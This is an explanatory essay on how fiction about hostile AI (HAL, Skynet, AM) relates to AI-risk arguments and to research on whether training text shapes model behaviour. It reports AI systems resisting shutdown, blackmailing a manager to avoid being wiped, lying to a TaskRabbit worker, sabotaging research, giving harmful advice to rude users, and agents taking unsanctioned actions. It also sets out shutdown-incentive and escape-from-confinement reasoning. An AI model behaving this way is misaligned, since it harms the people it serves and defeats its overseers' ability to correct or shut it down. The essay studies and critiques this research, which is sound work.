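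Admirers of the film disagree about which adviser mattered more. A Smithsonian editorial reproduced by Longterm Wiki credits Good with creating HAL and gives little credit to Kubrick and Clarke. The computer scientist David Stork, who made a documentary about HAL, thinks only Kubrick and Clarke did more than Minsky to shape the film's vision of computing. Minsky says Kubrick told him almost nothing about the story, so Minsky's advice probably made HAL more plausible without supplying its reason to kill.

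A few years before he helped to create HAL, Clarke dismissed the popular idea of the malevolent machine as absurd, though he did expect machines to take over. Infostory's *2001* (2018) quotes the book in which he dismissed it, *Profiles of the Future*.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist, was both a novelist and a theorist. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that people would no longer be able to predict their own future after Good's intelligence explosion. He thought science fiction writers had perhaps felt the effect first. They had once set stories about godlike minds millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now led them to something unknowable within decades. In a 2005 talk to computing specialists, Vinge listed his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* as an illustration of one possible future and his 1993 paper under another.

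Vinge's case against locking up a superintelligence shows how a story can become an argument that readers can check. He asks us to imagine being shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than we do. If we spent ten years planning an escape, they would do only about five minutes' worth of thinking in that time. The argument has weak points, since thinking fast doesn't help a prisoner who has no way to get out, but readers can find them without knowing Vinge's novels.

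In these documented cases, a researcher named fiction as a source or worked on a film. Burden et al. make a looser claim when they call the alignment problem a refinement of fears found in *Frankenstein*, in Asimov, and in Samuel Butler's "Darwin Among the Machines". The fears are similar, but researchers could have arrived at theirs without reading these works, because anyone who builds something powerful may worry about losing control of it.

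Few scholars have looked for firmer evidence. *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study based on interviews with twenty AI researchers in Britain, found that literature played a part in six areas of their working lives, including their choice of career and research topic. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, traced how reading influenced Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, and noted that few people had asked this about the scientists. Twenty interviews and one case study can show that fiction influences some researchers, but not that the field would have had different concerns without it.

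### The objection that malice is the wrong fear

People who work on AI risk usually object that fiction gives the machine the wrong motive. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark helped to found, publishes a list of myths about AI, including the myth that AI will turn evil or become conscious. According to the list, the real worry is a competent AI whose goals differ from ours. Tegmark illustrates the argument from indifference with engineers who flood an anthill when they build a dam, though they don't hate the ants.

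Stuart Russell made the argument more precise in a short 2014 essay, "Of Myths and Moonshine". His concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of a goal that leaves out something we care about. A system that optimizes a few quantities will often push the quantities it ignores to extremes. Suppose a program chooses a car's speed and is scored only on journey time. It will pick the car's top speed, even if that is dangerous. A better optimizer would find an even faster and more dangerous route.

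There is good reason to take a machine seriously without first asking whether it is conscious or angry. The novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that AI would be malicious by default. He pointed out that evolution has left people with "fang and talon", and that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign.

In his report, Eden separates scientific hypotheses about superintelligence from what he calls "pulp" singularities, such as those in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity, although a body yields very little. Eden complains that critics often refute the plot of such a film and believe they have refuted the researchers, and that some have even attributed film plots to writers who had explicitly rejected them. But he says some stories have greatly helped people understand AI's risks, and he regards the machines in *2001* and *Ex Machina*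 as subtler and more rational than those in pulp films.

The journalist Kelsey Piper made the same objection more bluntly on a podcast in 2021, after Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether it was for real. She said films in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of such films will naturally find the subject ridiculous.

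### The case that AI risk is like *The Terminator*

A writer using the name skluug replied to Piper in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI. skluug's answer to Yglesias is yes, apart from the time travel. skluug argues that the film's plot is believable because people may one day build AI that is more powerful than they are and may not share their goals. Researchers worry about AI for the same two reasons.

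The essay accuses people who deny the likeness of motivated reasoning, on the grounds that they know audiences find *The Terminator* silly and don't want to sound silly themselves. But audiences find the film silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity in it. An expert who says "it's not like *The Terminator*" and then describes machines killing everyone will leave listeners wondering whether they have misunderstood. Yglesias later defended Terminator analogies in his newsletter, stressing Skynet rather than the killer robots.

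Some of the denials rest on a poor memory of the film. In a Vox article, "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator", Dylan Matthews wrote that people built Skynet to slaughter other people, which doesn't happen in the film. He later admitted that he hadn't seen it for a while. The article also discussed a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, and presented this as machines persuading and manipulating people. Christiano objected that he had meant every kind of influence, with control of the military as a central example, and said this part of his work "really is more like Terminator".

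Skluug also thinks a well-known story could win public support. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how people watched a comet strike Jupiter, two asteroid films followed, and programmes to track asteroids gained lasting support from both American parties. This precedent offers Skluug's view limited support, because Ord says only that the films coincided with the political support, and he isn't optimistic about repeating the success with other risks. Astronomers could also photograph the comet's impact and count the asteroids, which isn't possible with future AI takeovers.

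A more serious problem is that the two-step argument is too general to single out *The Terminator*. AM and Bostrom's paperclip maker are also more powerful than people and don't share their goals. If "like *The Terminator*" means only that, the comparison is true, but all it adds is other details from the film, which the listener has to disregard. To be useful, the comparison has to identify something that real AI risk shares with Skynet in particular.

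### Skynet's story compared with the real concerns

The *Terminator* films give Skynet's history in two short speeches. In the 1984 film, a soldier from the future explains that people trusted a new defence network to run everything, and that it "got smart". It then saw all people as a threat, not only the enemy, and took a microsecond to decide to exterminate them. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the network goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

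Military deployment is the best match. In the sequel, a contractor's computers first fly bombers without crews, with a perfect record, so Congress funds the larger system and people hand over strategic decisions to it. Although a thousand faultless flights are good evidence about the next flight, they are poor evidence about what the same technology would do with nuclear weapons, which it has never controlled. People could believably make this mistake without being wicked or stupid, because they extend their trust from a task they have tested to one they can't test.

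The attempt to shut Skynet down, which appears only in the sequel, also resembles a problem that researchers study. Skluug treats the sequel's speech as repeating the first film's, but in the earlier speech nobody tries to shut Skynet down, and it attacks because of what people might do. Either motive fits the argument from instrumental goals.

The films never say what goal Skynet wants to stay on for. The researchers argue that survival is a means to some other goal, and that a system might accept a shutdown if it could rely on others to achieve that goal. Skynet seems to want to live in the way an animal does, and Eden calls an instinct of that kind, arriving along with self-awareness, anthropomorphic.

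The films also make the remedy look easier than it is, since a viewer may conclude that Skynet's builders should have made it willing to be switched off. Burden et al. summarize work by Nate Soares and colleagues on why this is hard. Suppose a machine expects 10 points from finishing its task. If being switched off is worth 5 points, it resists. If being switched off is worth 15, it has an incentive to frighten its operators into switching it off. Setting the value at exactly 10 encourages gambling. A reckless plan that brings 20 points or none, with equal chances, averages 10, the same as a safe plan. But if the machine can provoke a shutdown whenever the gamble fails, it gets 20 or 10, averaging 15, so it prefers the reckless plan.

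The script supports skluug's view of Skynet's hostility over that of Eden, who calls Skynet malevolent. Neither speech mentions hatred. After the war, the machines run extermination camps and keep some prisoners alive because they are useful for loading bodies, whereas AM keeps its prisoners alive to hurt them. Piper's phrase "deep loathing" therefore describes AM quite well but is a poor description of Skynet.

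Skynet's planning matches researchers' fears less well. It starts a nuclear war while it still depends on people to run the power stations and factories that supply its electricity and spare parts. A more capable system would behave well until it no longer needed people. *Terminator 3* (2003) comes a little closer, since Skynet spreads a computer virus and the generals connect Skynet to their networks to fight the virus. Skluug admits that the war is a roughly fair fight because there would otherwise be no film, and concludes that the real danger would be "worse than Terminator". Skluug may be right, but this conclusion means conceding much of Matthews's point, since an audience that expects a visible war will look for the danger too late.

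### The charge that takeover is itself a fiction

Other critics think the researchers who reject *The Terminator* are telling a more respectable version of the same story. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), an essay by Amanda Gefter, argues that tales of AI acquiring a will to survive, seizing resources and manipulating people reveal more about us than about language models. Omohundro and Bostrom predict the first two from instrumental goals, so her criticism applies to the serious argument as well as the films.

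Gefter begins with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television and in the *New York Times*. In his telling, OpenAI's GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out robots, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people, and asked a worker to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. Gefter calls this version "wildly misleading" and points to the transcripts. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organization, ran the test, steered the model towards TaskRabbit and carried out its steps on the web. GPT-4 did produce the excuse about its eyesight, after writing that it should not reveal that it was a robot. Harari was right that the model lied, but his audience gasped at the idea that it had hired a worker on its own initiative, which it had not.

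Sceptics made similar charges long before chatbots. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many more examples but rejects nearly all of them. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said people were confusing real advances in one part of AI with the enormous task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". In a 2015 interview, Michael Littman said that designing safety measures for such machines was "like trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars".

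Another roboticist, Alan Winfield, argued in 2014 that a catastrophe requires a long chain of events: people build an AI equal to a human, it comes to understand its own workings, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts consuming resources, and people fail to unplug it. If each of the five steps has an even chance given the ones before, the probability of all five is about 3%. Separating the steps is useful because a vivid story makes every one feel certain. But the result depends heavily on the guesses. At 80% for each step, it rises to 33%. The chain also describes only one route, and a system might do terrible damage without redesigning itself first. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI already does harm and that the danger grows with its abilities, which is true but doesn't give a probability for any of the steps.

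Littman's argument was fair in 2015, when nobody had a general-purpose agent to study, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face are, in his terms, a car, though not yet a fast one. Brooks's demand for sentience and volition now seems irrelevant, since those agents did their damage whether or not they had either.

The charge of projection is a good warning about how people describe a system's behaviour, and Harari's anecdote shows why they need it. But it doesn't establish what the system will do, because a fear that begins in a story may still be correct. I. J. Good took his point about control partly from science fiction, and refuting it requires showing that people could keep control.

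### The company behind the villain

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but think the fictional villain distracts people from the technology's owners. In 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that present harms follow from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing the exploitation of workers.

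The argument is strongest on responsibility. If a machine has a will of its own, its maker can look like another victim. A company that warns about a future superintelligence can appear conscientious while it decides what data to take and which workers to replace. *The Terminator* contains this criticism, since a contractor builds Skynet and Congress pays for it, but popular references to the film rarely mention either.

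But a company's misconduct and its system's misbehaviour can both contribute to the same incident. OpenAI set impossible tasks and kept testing after alarms, and its agents also did things their instructions forbade. The company's decisions explain why the agents had the chance to work together, but not why they did so. Vinge's essay connects the two. He thought a runaway was inevitable if it was possible at all, because advances bring such a large competitive advantage that banning them would only ensure "that someone else will get them first". On that view, nobody would stop a runaway because companies and governments are competing with each other.

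### What AI experts call the main misconception

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI specialists to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. He e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. The paper prints ten of their answers to this question, and they contradict one another.

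Of the ten people whose answers Field selected, one named as a mistake the belief that AI will develop consciousness and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another thought it was a mistake to believe that AI will eventually behave in any way that destroys humans, while a third thought the mistake was to rule out catastrophe. A fourth said the most pressing risk was "not 'evil AI destroying humanity' but 'evil corporations using AI in unethical ways'". Someone else complained that people look for a rogue AI and overlook slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Another answered that AIs can be turned off if they behave badly. Only one of the ten answers mentions films, but because Field selected them, they can't show how common each view is.

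The rating questions are more informative. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Many specialists therefore take Skynet's basic conflict seriously. The wording is unfortunate, though, because Eden and others use "spontaneously" to describe the film version they reject. Experts who agreed may have been thinking of a survival instinct or of the argument that staying on helps an AI achieve its goals.

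Field suggests that scepticism may come largely from unfamiliarity with the technical arguments, and that cartoonish public versions of the problem, such as *The Terminator*, may explain why even experts don't know them. In the survey, 63% of experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the researchers' name for the argument about instrumental goals. (According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Those who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated.

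That link is weak, however. The correlation is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers, apparently only seven people judging by the group's averages, knew the terms well and worried most.

Field's own experiment also counts against the explanation. Each participant read one of four short texts, one of which was Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", and their opinions hardly changed. They read for only five minutes, and only 87 people got past this stage, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of longer study. But it suggests that experts would probably still disagree if someone explained that AI risk isn't about Skynet. The survey did not ask what films participants had seen, so it provides no evidence about the influence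 of *The Terminator*.

### Demonstrations designed to be retold

Researchers who reject film villains as examples still need memorable ones, and some now create their own. The best known is Anthropic's blackmail experiment, in which models in a fictional office threatened a manager who planned to replace them. A member of the company's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the experiment was to have something to describe to policymakers. The researcher wanted results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about misalignment, according to the passage Willison quotes.

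This has a reasonable defence. Car crash tests are planned too, and that doesn't make them dishonest. If no legislator remembers a dry result, it may protect nobody. The remark also comes from one unnamed employee and describes why the team wanted the result, which doesn't affect whether the models really produced the threats.

A crash test imitates a common accident at a stated speed, but a team that wants a visceral result may keep adjusting its scenario until it gets one. Suppose researchers try 200 invented workplaces, and a model does something shocking in two of them. They write up the more dramatic one, where the model did it in 90% of runs. The figure is correct, but a policymaker who hears "90%" has learned almost nothing about how the model behaves in an ordinary office. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute raised a related objection in 2025, when they compared studies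 of scheming AI with the ape-language research of the 1970s. The ape researchers had also relied on striking anecdotes, used too few controls and described their subjects in human terms.

Retelling makes the problem worse. The GPT-4 captcha test had a full transcript, yet the version that reached a talk show left out the researchers and had the machine acting alone. A blackmail story is even more likely to lose its set-up, because it already resembles a thriller, with a threatened character, a secret and a deadline, and listeners who know HAL will supply the motive themselves.

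Since July 2026, people who want to alarm policymakers have been able to cite the Hugging Face break-in, which nobody staged as a warning. It is a less effective anecdote because the speaker first has to explain what a scorer is.

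## How stories about hostile AI affect the models trained on them

Developers pretrain language models on a large part of what people have put online, including film scripts, fan fiction, plot summaries and decades of argument about whether AI will kill everyone. Stories about hostile AI might therefore affect the models more than they affect people, who can form an opinion of AI without ever seeing *The Terminator*. The effect on models is also easier to test, because researchers can remove these stories from one model's training text and compare that model with one trained on the full text. A similar test on people may be impossible, since there may be no population left that has never heard of killer robots.

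### Self-fulfilling misalignment and the persona selection model

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that descriptions of misaligned AIs in a model's training text make the model less aligned. The alignment researcher Alex Turner discussed it in a 2025 essay, and *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested it by training models from scratch.

Describing an AI's behaviour in training text can change how a model behaves. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. Although the training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, the model answered in German when the researchers told it to answer as Pangolin. Similarly, a model whose training text often describes AIs resisting shutdown might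 resist shutdown when told in a prompt that it is an AI.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, explain such results with what they call the persona selection model. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many kinds of people and characters, including fictional AIs. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, the language model is like an author, and users talk to a character it is writing. Marks and colleagues do not claim to have invented the idea, which is older than the name.

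Some of the evidence is odd behaviour that nobody would have trained on purpose. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver an order in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, ending with "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Training is very unlikely to have rewarded a wish for paperclips, so the model probably took the goal from writing about dangerous AI. Because the researchers supplied the premise of a secret goal, the test doesn't show that Opus 4 had one.

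The persona selection model could be true even if fictional villains have little influence, since the Assistant may draw more on librarians and technical support staff than on HAL. The account could also be incomplete, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains. They discuss the possibility that the underlying model has aims of its own and only acts the part of the Assistant. In that case, better stories might improve the Assistant's behaviour without changing the underlying model's aims.

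### The 2025 blackmail experiment

The best-known case of a model behaving like a film villain comes from a test that Anthropic published in 2025. An AI agent reads the e-mail of an invented company. It learns that Kyle, a manager, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In one version, the agent's instructions tell it to serve American interests, while the company's new leaders have other priorities. Many models used e-mail to threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

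Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes an Anthropic statement that earlier Claude models attempted blackmail "up to 96% of the time". The rate varied greatly with the model and the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three similar Anthropic tests, which offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

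Anthropic also designed the scenarios so that models had no ethical way to achieve their goals. It reported that models preferred ethical methods when these were available, and that it knew of no case of the unethical behavior in real use. Models from other companies behaved similarly in the test.

In a typical example, the model writes in its reasoning that blackmail is "an ethical gray area" and that the model can't serve American interests once it has been decommissioned. The second claim is the argument from instrumental goals, and the model may have worked out for itself why staying on was useful. But a machine in a thriller would make the same argument, so the reasoning alone can't show whether a model is planning like Omohundro's hypothetical AI or continuing a story about one.

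### Anthropic's explanation

A year later, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated three possible causes of the behaviour. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Training in other skills, such as coding, might have had a harmful side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model went back to what it had learned in pretraining.

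Anthropic's researchers concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible for the blackmail. Nearly all the safety examples used to train the Claude 4 models were ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail test gave the model tools and a job. The researchers' later experiments support this explanation. Adding descriptions of tools to the chat exercises made models behave better in the tests, even when the tools were useless for the task.

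They rejected the other two explanations because further post-training improved their test models' behaviour. This is reasonable evidence against the first explanation but weak evidence against the second. The scored exercises in that post-training were all aimed at making a model harmless, so they could not show whether scored exercises in coding or other skills would have made its behaviour worse. The second explanation isn't far-fetched, since OpenAI had trained persistence into the model that led the Hugging Face break-in.

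The gap explains why training failed to prevent blackmail, but not why a model would resort to blackmail without that training. Kutasov and colleagues propose that Claude treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts like the AIs usually found in such stories. As evidence, they cite a test in which an agent could sabotage cancer research. Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a random name instead of Claude. Presumably the safety training had linked good behaviour to the character called Claude, and under another name the model drew more on what it had learned about AIs in general. But the misconduct rate was still quite high under the name Claude, and the team did not report the same comparison for blackmail.

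Models trained on documents about Claude's character gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", which also suggests this kind of split. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, did this.

The team then tried to change a model's expectations of AIs by training it on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A language model wrote the stories, which totaled 14 million tokens, or roughly a hundred novels. They were not about blackmail, but misconduct in the tests fell significantly. In a larger experiment, the team combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

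Some of the stories showed what the researchers call good "mental health", with characters who set boundaries, handle criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. Many of these characters only have to deal with an awkward user. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

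The most efficient training data was a set of chats in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. It contained no stories about AIs. The table compares Sonnet 4's results after training on these chats with its results after training on imitations of the test itself. The rates are averages over blackmail, sabotage and framing.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misconduct rate |
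|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in scenarios like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusing, with ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. For the final version, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

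Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail tests (The Next Web, 2026). The result is less impressive for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic trained it on scenarios much like the tests. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and came close to zero for blackmail, but Kutasov and colleagues say it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. They also warn that a score of zero applies only to the situations they tested. A later Claude model, Mythos 5, took most of the unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded in July 2026.

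### Training models with and without talk of AI

Kutasov and colleagues worked with models that had already learned from the internet, so they could add good examples but not remove the bad ones. In a project for the research group Geodesic Research, Tice and colleagues trained small models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens.

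One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used word lists to find documents that discussed AI or negatively portrayed intelligent non-human characters such as HAL, then replaced those documents, which made up about 9% of the text. Two more models learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of added machine-written documents. One model's added documents described AIs behaving badly, and the other's described AIs behaving well.

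The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the AI's own. The researchers had written thousands of documents about situations similar to those in most of the questions. They wrote none for the other 1,503 questions, so that they could test whether any effect carried over to situations the new documents did not cover.

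The last column below shows the models' results after identical post-training. These results are for the questions with matching documents, using a prompt that told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned answers, matching questions | Misaligned answers, held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
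| Most talk of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added only in the last tenth | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, so it was slightly inclined towards good behaviour. The evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment comes from the differences between models. Removing discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rate by 14 points on the matching questions and 18 on the others. Adding examples of AI behaving badly late in training raised it well above 50%.

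Adding bad examples throughout training had a much smaller effect, and none on the held-out questions. After post-training, the model trained on these examples gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. The researchers suggest that learning early what bad behaviour looks like may make a model easier to train out of it. They don't have a full explanation, and this model had already started to improve before post-training, while still learning from bad examples. When the bad examples came only near the end of training, the harm persisted after post-training, so timing seems to matter as well as quantity.

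The good examples had by far the largest effect, partly because of how the researchers wrote them. The documents described situations like those in the questions, explained what the AI chose and gave its reasons for rejecting the alternative. Tice and colleagues also tried ordinary stories, including one set of out-of-copyright fiction rewritten to include a friendly AI. Huckleberry Finn, for example, gained an AI companion. This set had much less effect than the targeted documents, perhaps because most of the text described scenery and plot, or because a small model couldn't apply these stories to a question about successor AIs. Anthropic's stories worked better, but Anthropic used larger models and wrote the characters to follow its constitution.

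The researchers also gave the models a personality test, which covers traits closer to AM's than the main questions do. In one question, an AI has to judge whether it is all right to destroy someone's business as payback. Before post-training, the model trained on good examples scored lower for psychopathy and manipulativeness than the model trained on ordinary text. Post-training removed most of these differences. The study therefore gives little reason to think that training on text about hateful machines makes an assistant vengeful after post-training.

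This study is the closest thing to an outside check on Anthropic's explanation, and it supports the general idea that text about AI affects how AI models trained on it behave. It does not test blackmail. The models were far too weak to work as agents, so they only chose between two written answers. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per mixture, and their post-training left out the trial-and-error stage that modern developers rely on.

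### Which characters a model copies

Stories without robots may also influence models. *Story Imprinting* (2026), from the research group Truthful AI, tested whether an assistant picks up habits from human characters. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is helpful until the other person insults him, and then gives advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful.

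The model had been trained only to write stories, but it behaved like the character when the researchers chatted with it in the ordinary way. It never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, but it did so in 16% of conversations when the user became rude, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories. In one conversation about an electrical breaker that kept tripping, the model first gave safe advice, then recommended bypassing the breaker after an insult.

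The model copied some characters more than others. In another experiment, half the stories had a helpful adviser who started talking about bees whenever someone told him not to do something. The other half had a dismissive adviser who talked about crows instead. When told not to do something in a chat, the assistant talked about bees about 50% of the time and crows about 10%. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, crows became the more common topic. *Story Imprinting* calls this the affinity effect, because a persona copies most from characters who resemble it. The resemblance can be subtle, as the assistant also copied advisers with a Yale sweatshirt or a Cambridge mug more than twice as often as advisers from less famous universities.

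If this holds for ordinary fiction, HAL should influence an assistant more than AM does. HAL is polite and knowledgeable and answers the crew's questions until they threaten it, whereas AM never helps anyone. A courteous human adviser with a grudge might have as much influence as either. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about people. A developer who removed every story about AI from the training text would therefore leave much of the possible influence in place.

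*Story Imprinting* also cites earlier work that traced an assistant's statements to its training text. When an assistant said it did not want to be shut down, one of the documents that most influenced the statement was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

The effect is weaker in real training than in these experiments, because the stories were short and repetitive and the model trained on little else. Mixing the stories with text more like pretraining data made the copying substantially weaker.

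### Whether emergent misalignment is an evil persona

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples. In the original experiment, researchers trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws. Its output then began to include statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world, though the code mentioned neither.

The persona selection model has a neat explanation. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and the model shifts towards characters who would have given that reply. In terms of Bayes' rule,

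P(character | reply) ∝ P(character) × P(reply | character).

Suppose the model starts with a 99% chance that the Assistant is honest and a 1% chance that it is malicious. An honest assistant writes a security flaw into someone's code one time in 1,000, and a malicious one does it half the time. The chance that the Assistant is honest and writes a flaw is 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099, and the chance that it is malicious and writes one is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. After one flawed reply, the chance that it is malicious therefore rises to about 83%. If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a security class, both characters would be about equally likely to supply it, and the chance would stay near 1%. Models behave in roughly this way, though they don't do the sum explicitly. Training on the same flawed code does not cause broad misalignment when the prompts ask for the flaws.

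*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea. The researchers trained some models on an "evil" character's answers to questions about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and others on advice that was merely wrong. The models trained on the evil character's answers became much more misaligned in unrelated conversations, but kept their general knowledge. But only the evil character's answers contained malice, so it isn't surprising that training on them produced more of it.

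*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model has not become a general villain. A language model converts each prompt into a long list of numbers, and prompts it treats as similar have similar lists. Li and colleagues used these lists to measure how close hundreds of prompts were to the bad training examples, then rated how evil the trained models' answers were. Prompts closer to the training examples tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil.

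Models that had not received the bad training but were simply told to be evil misbehaved in a different pattern, which had almost no correlation on average (−0.08) with that of the trained models. Rewriting the same bad training examples in another form, such as turning medical advice into computer code, reduced the resulting misalignment by about half.

This counts strongly against a complete switch to an evil character, which should be just as nasty about any subject. It is weaker evidence against personas in general, because a character can behave worse in some situations than in others. *Story Imprinting* raises a different problem for the persona explanation. Its models were trained on third-person stories, which are not evidence about what the Assistant is like, and they copied habits that belong to no familiar character, such as talking about bees. The paper suggests that the models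 had learned what tends to follow a certain kind of moment in a conversation, and applied this wherever a similar moment occurred.

All this concerns training after pretraining, so it doesn't show where an evil character would come from in the first place. Tice and colleagues looked for a connection to pretraining and found that adding good examples at that stage did not protect a model against emergent misalignment later.

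### Did science fiction make Claude blackmail people?

Anthropic's announcement in May 2026 was broader than the headlines about it. The company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which covers newspaper columns and safety research as well as novels. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) narrowed this to one genre, and Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026) narrowed it to stories. The technical post does mention science fiction, but only as the place where the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs.

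Some later writers treat the matter as settled. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, compares developers to parents who tell toddlers only about people's worst decisions, and calls it predictable that Claude behaves like the AIs it has read about.

The success of Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AI doesn't prove that stories about hostile AI caused Claude to blackmail Kyle, because training can correct a behavior without reversing its cause. Advice about users' dilemmas worked at least as well, and nobody concludes from this that bad advice caused the blackmail. The stories may have helped by giving the model a clear example of how an AI should behave in a difficult position, which its safety training had failed to provide.

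Testing whether a kind of text affects a model requires removing that text from the training data, as Tice and colleagues did. But their filter removed fiction together with news, technical articles and safety writing, and the documents they added mixed research papers, news, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. The drop from 45% to 31% could be due to any of these. Safety writing is a plausible cause because it describes scheming AIs in more practical detail than most novels do. For example, the paperclip goal that Claude Opus 4 produced comes from Bostrom and is not the goal of any famous film villain.

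An experiment could separate the effects of fiction about AI from those of safety writing. Researchers would train four models: one on ordinary text, one without fiction about AI, one without safety writing, and one without either. If fiction were the main cause, removing it would help much more than removing the safety writing. Tice and colleagues estimate that one of their models costs about $35,000 to train, so four would cost around $140,000. But models of that size are too weak to take the blackmail test, and larger ones cost far more.

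Much of the evidence also comes from Anthropic, which chose the tests, trained the models and benefits if people believe it has solved the problem. Futurism's *Blame Game* accuses the company of blaming the internet at large, and compares it to rivals who publicise a threat and then sell the solution. This is a fair criticism of the social media announcement, but in the technical post Anthropic mainly blames its own safety training, and says other laboratories need to repeat the work because their models may respond differently. Other companies' models behaved similarly in 2025, which fits the idea that they had all learned from the same stories, but those companies also used similar training methods.

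The Next Web objects that the explanation doesn't help Kyle, who receives the same letter whether the model wants to survive or is only imitating a character who does. The harm is the same, but the distinction matters to engineers. They might stop a model that is imitating a character by giving it a better one to imitate, whereas a model pursuing a goal might look for another method.

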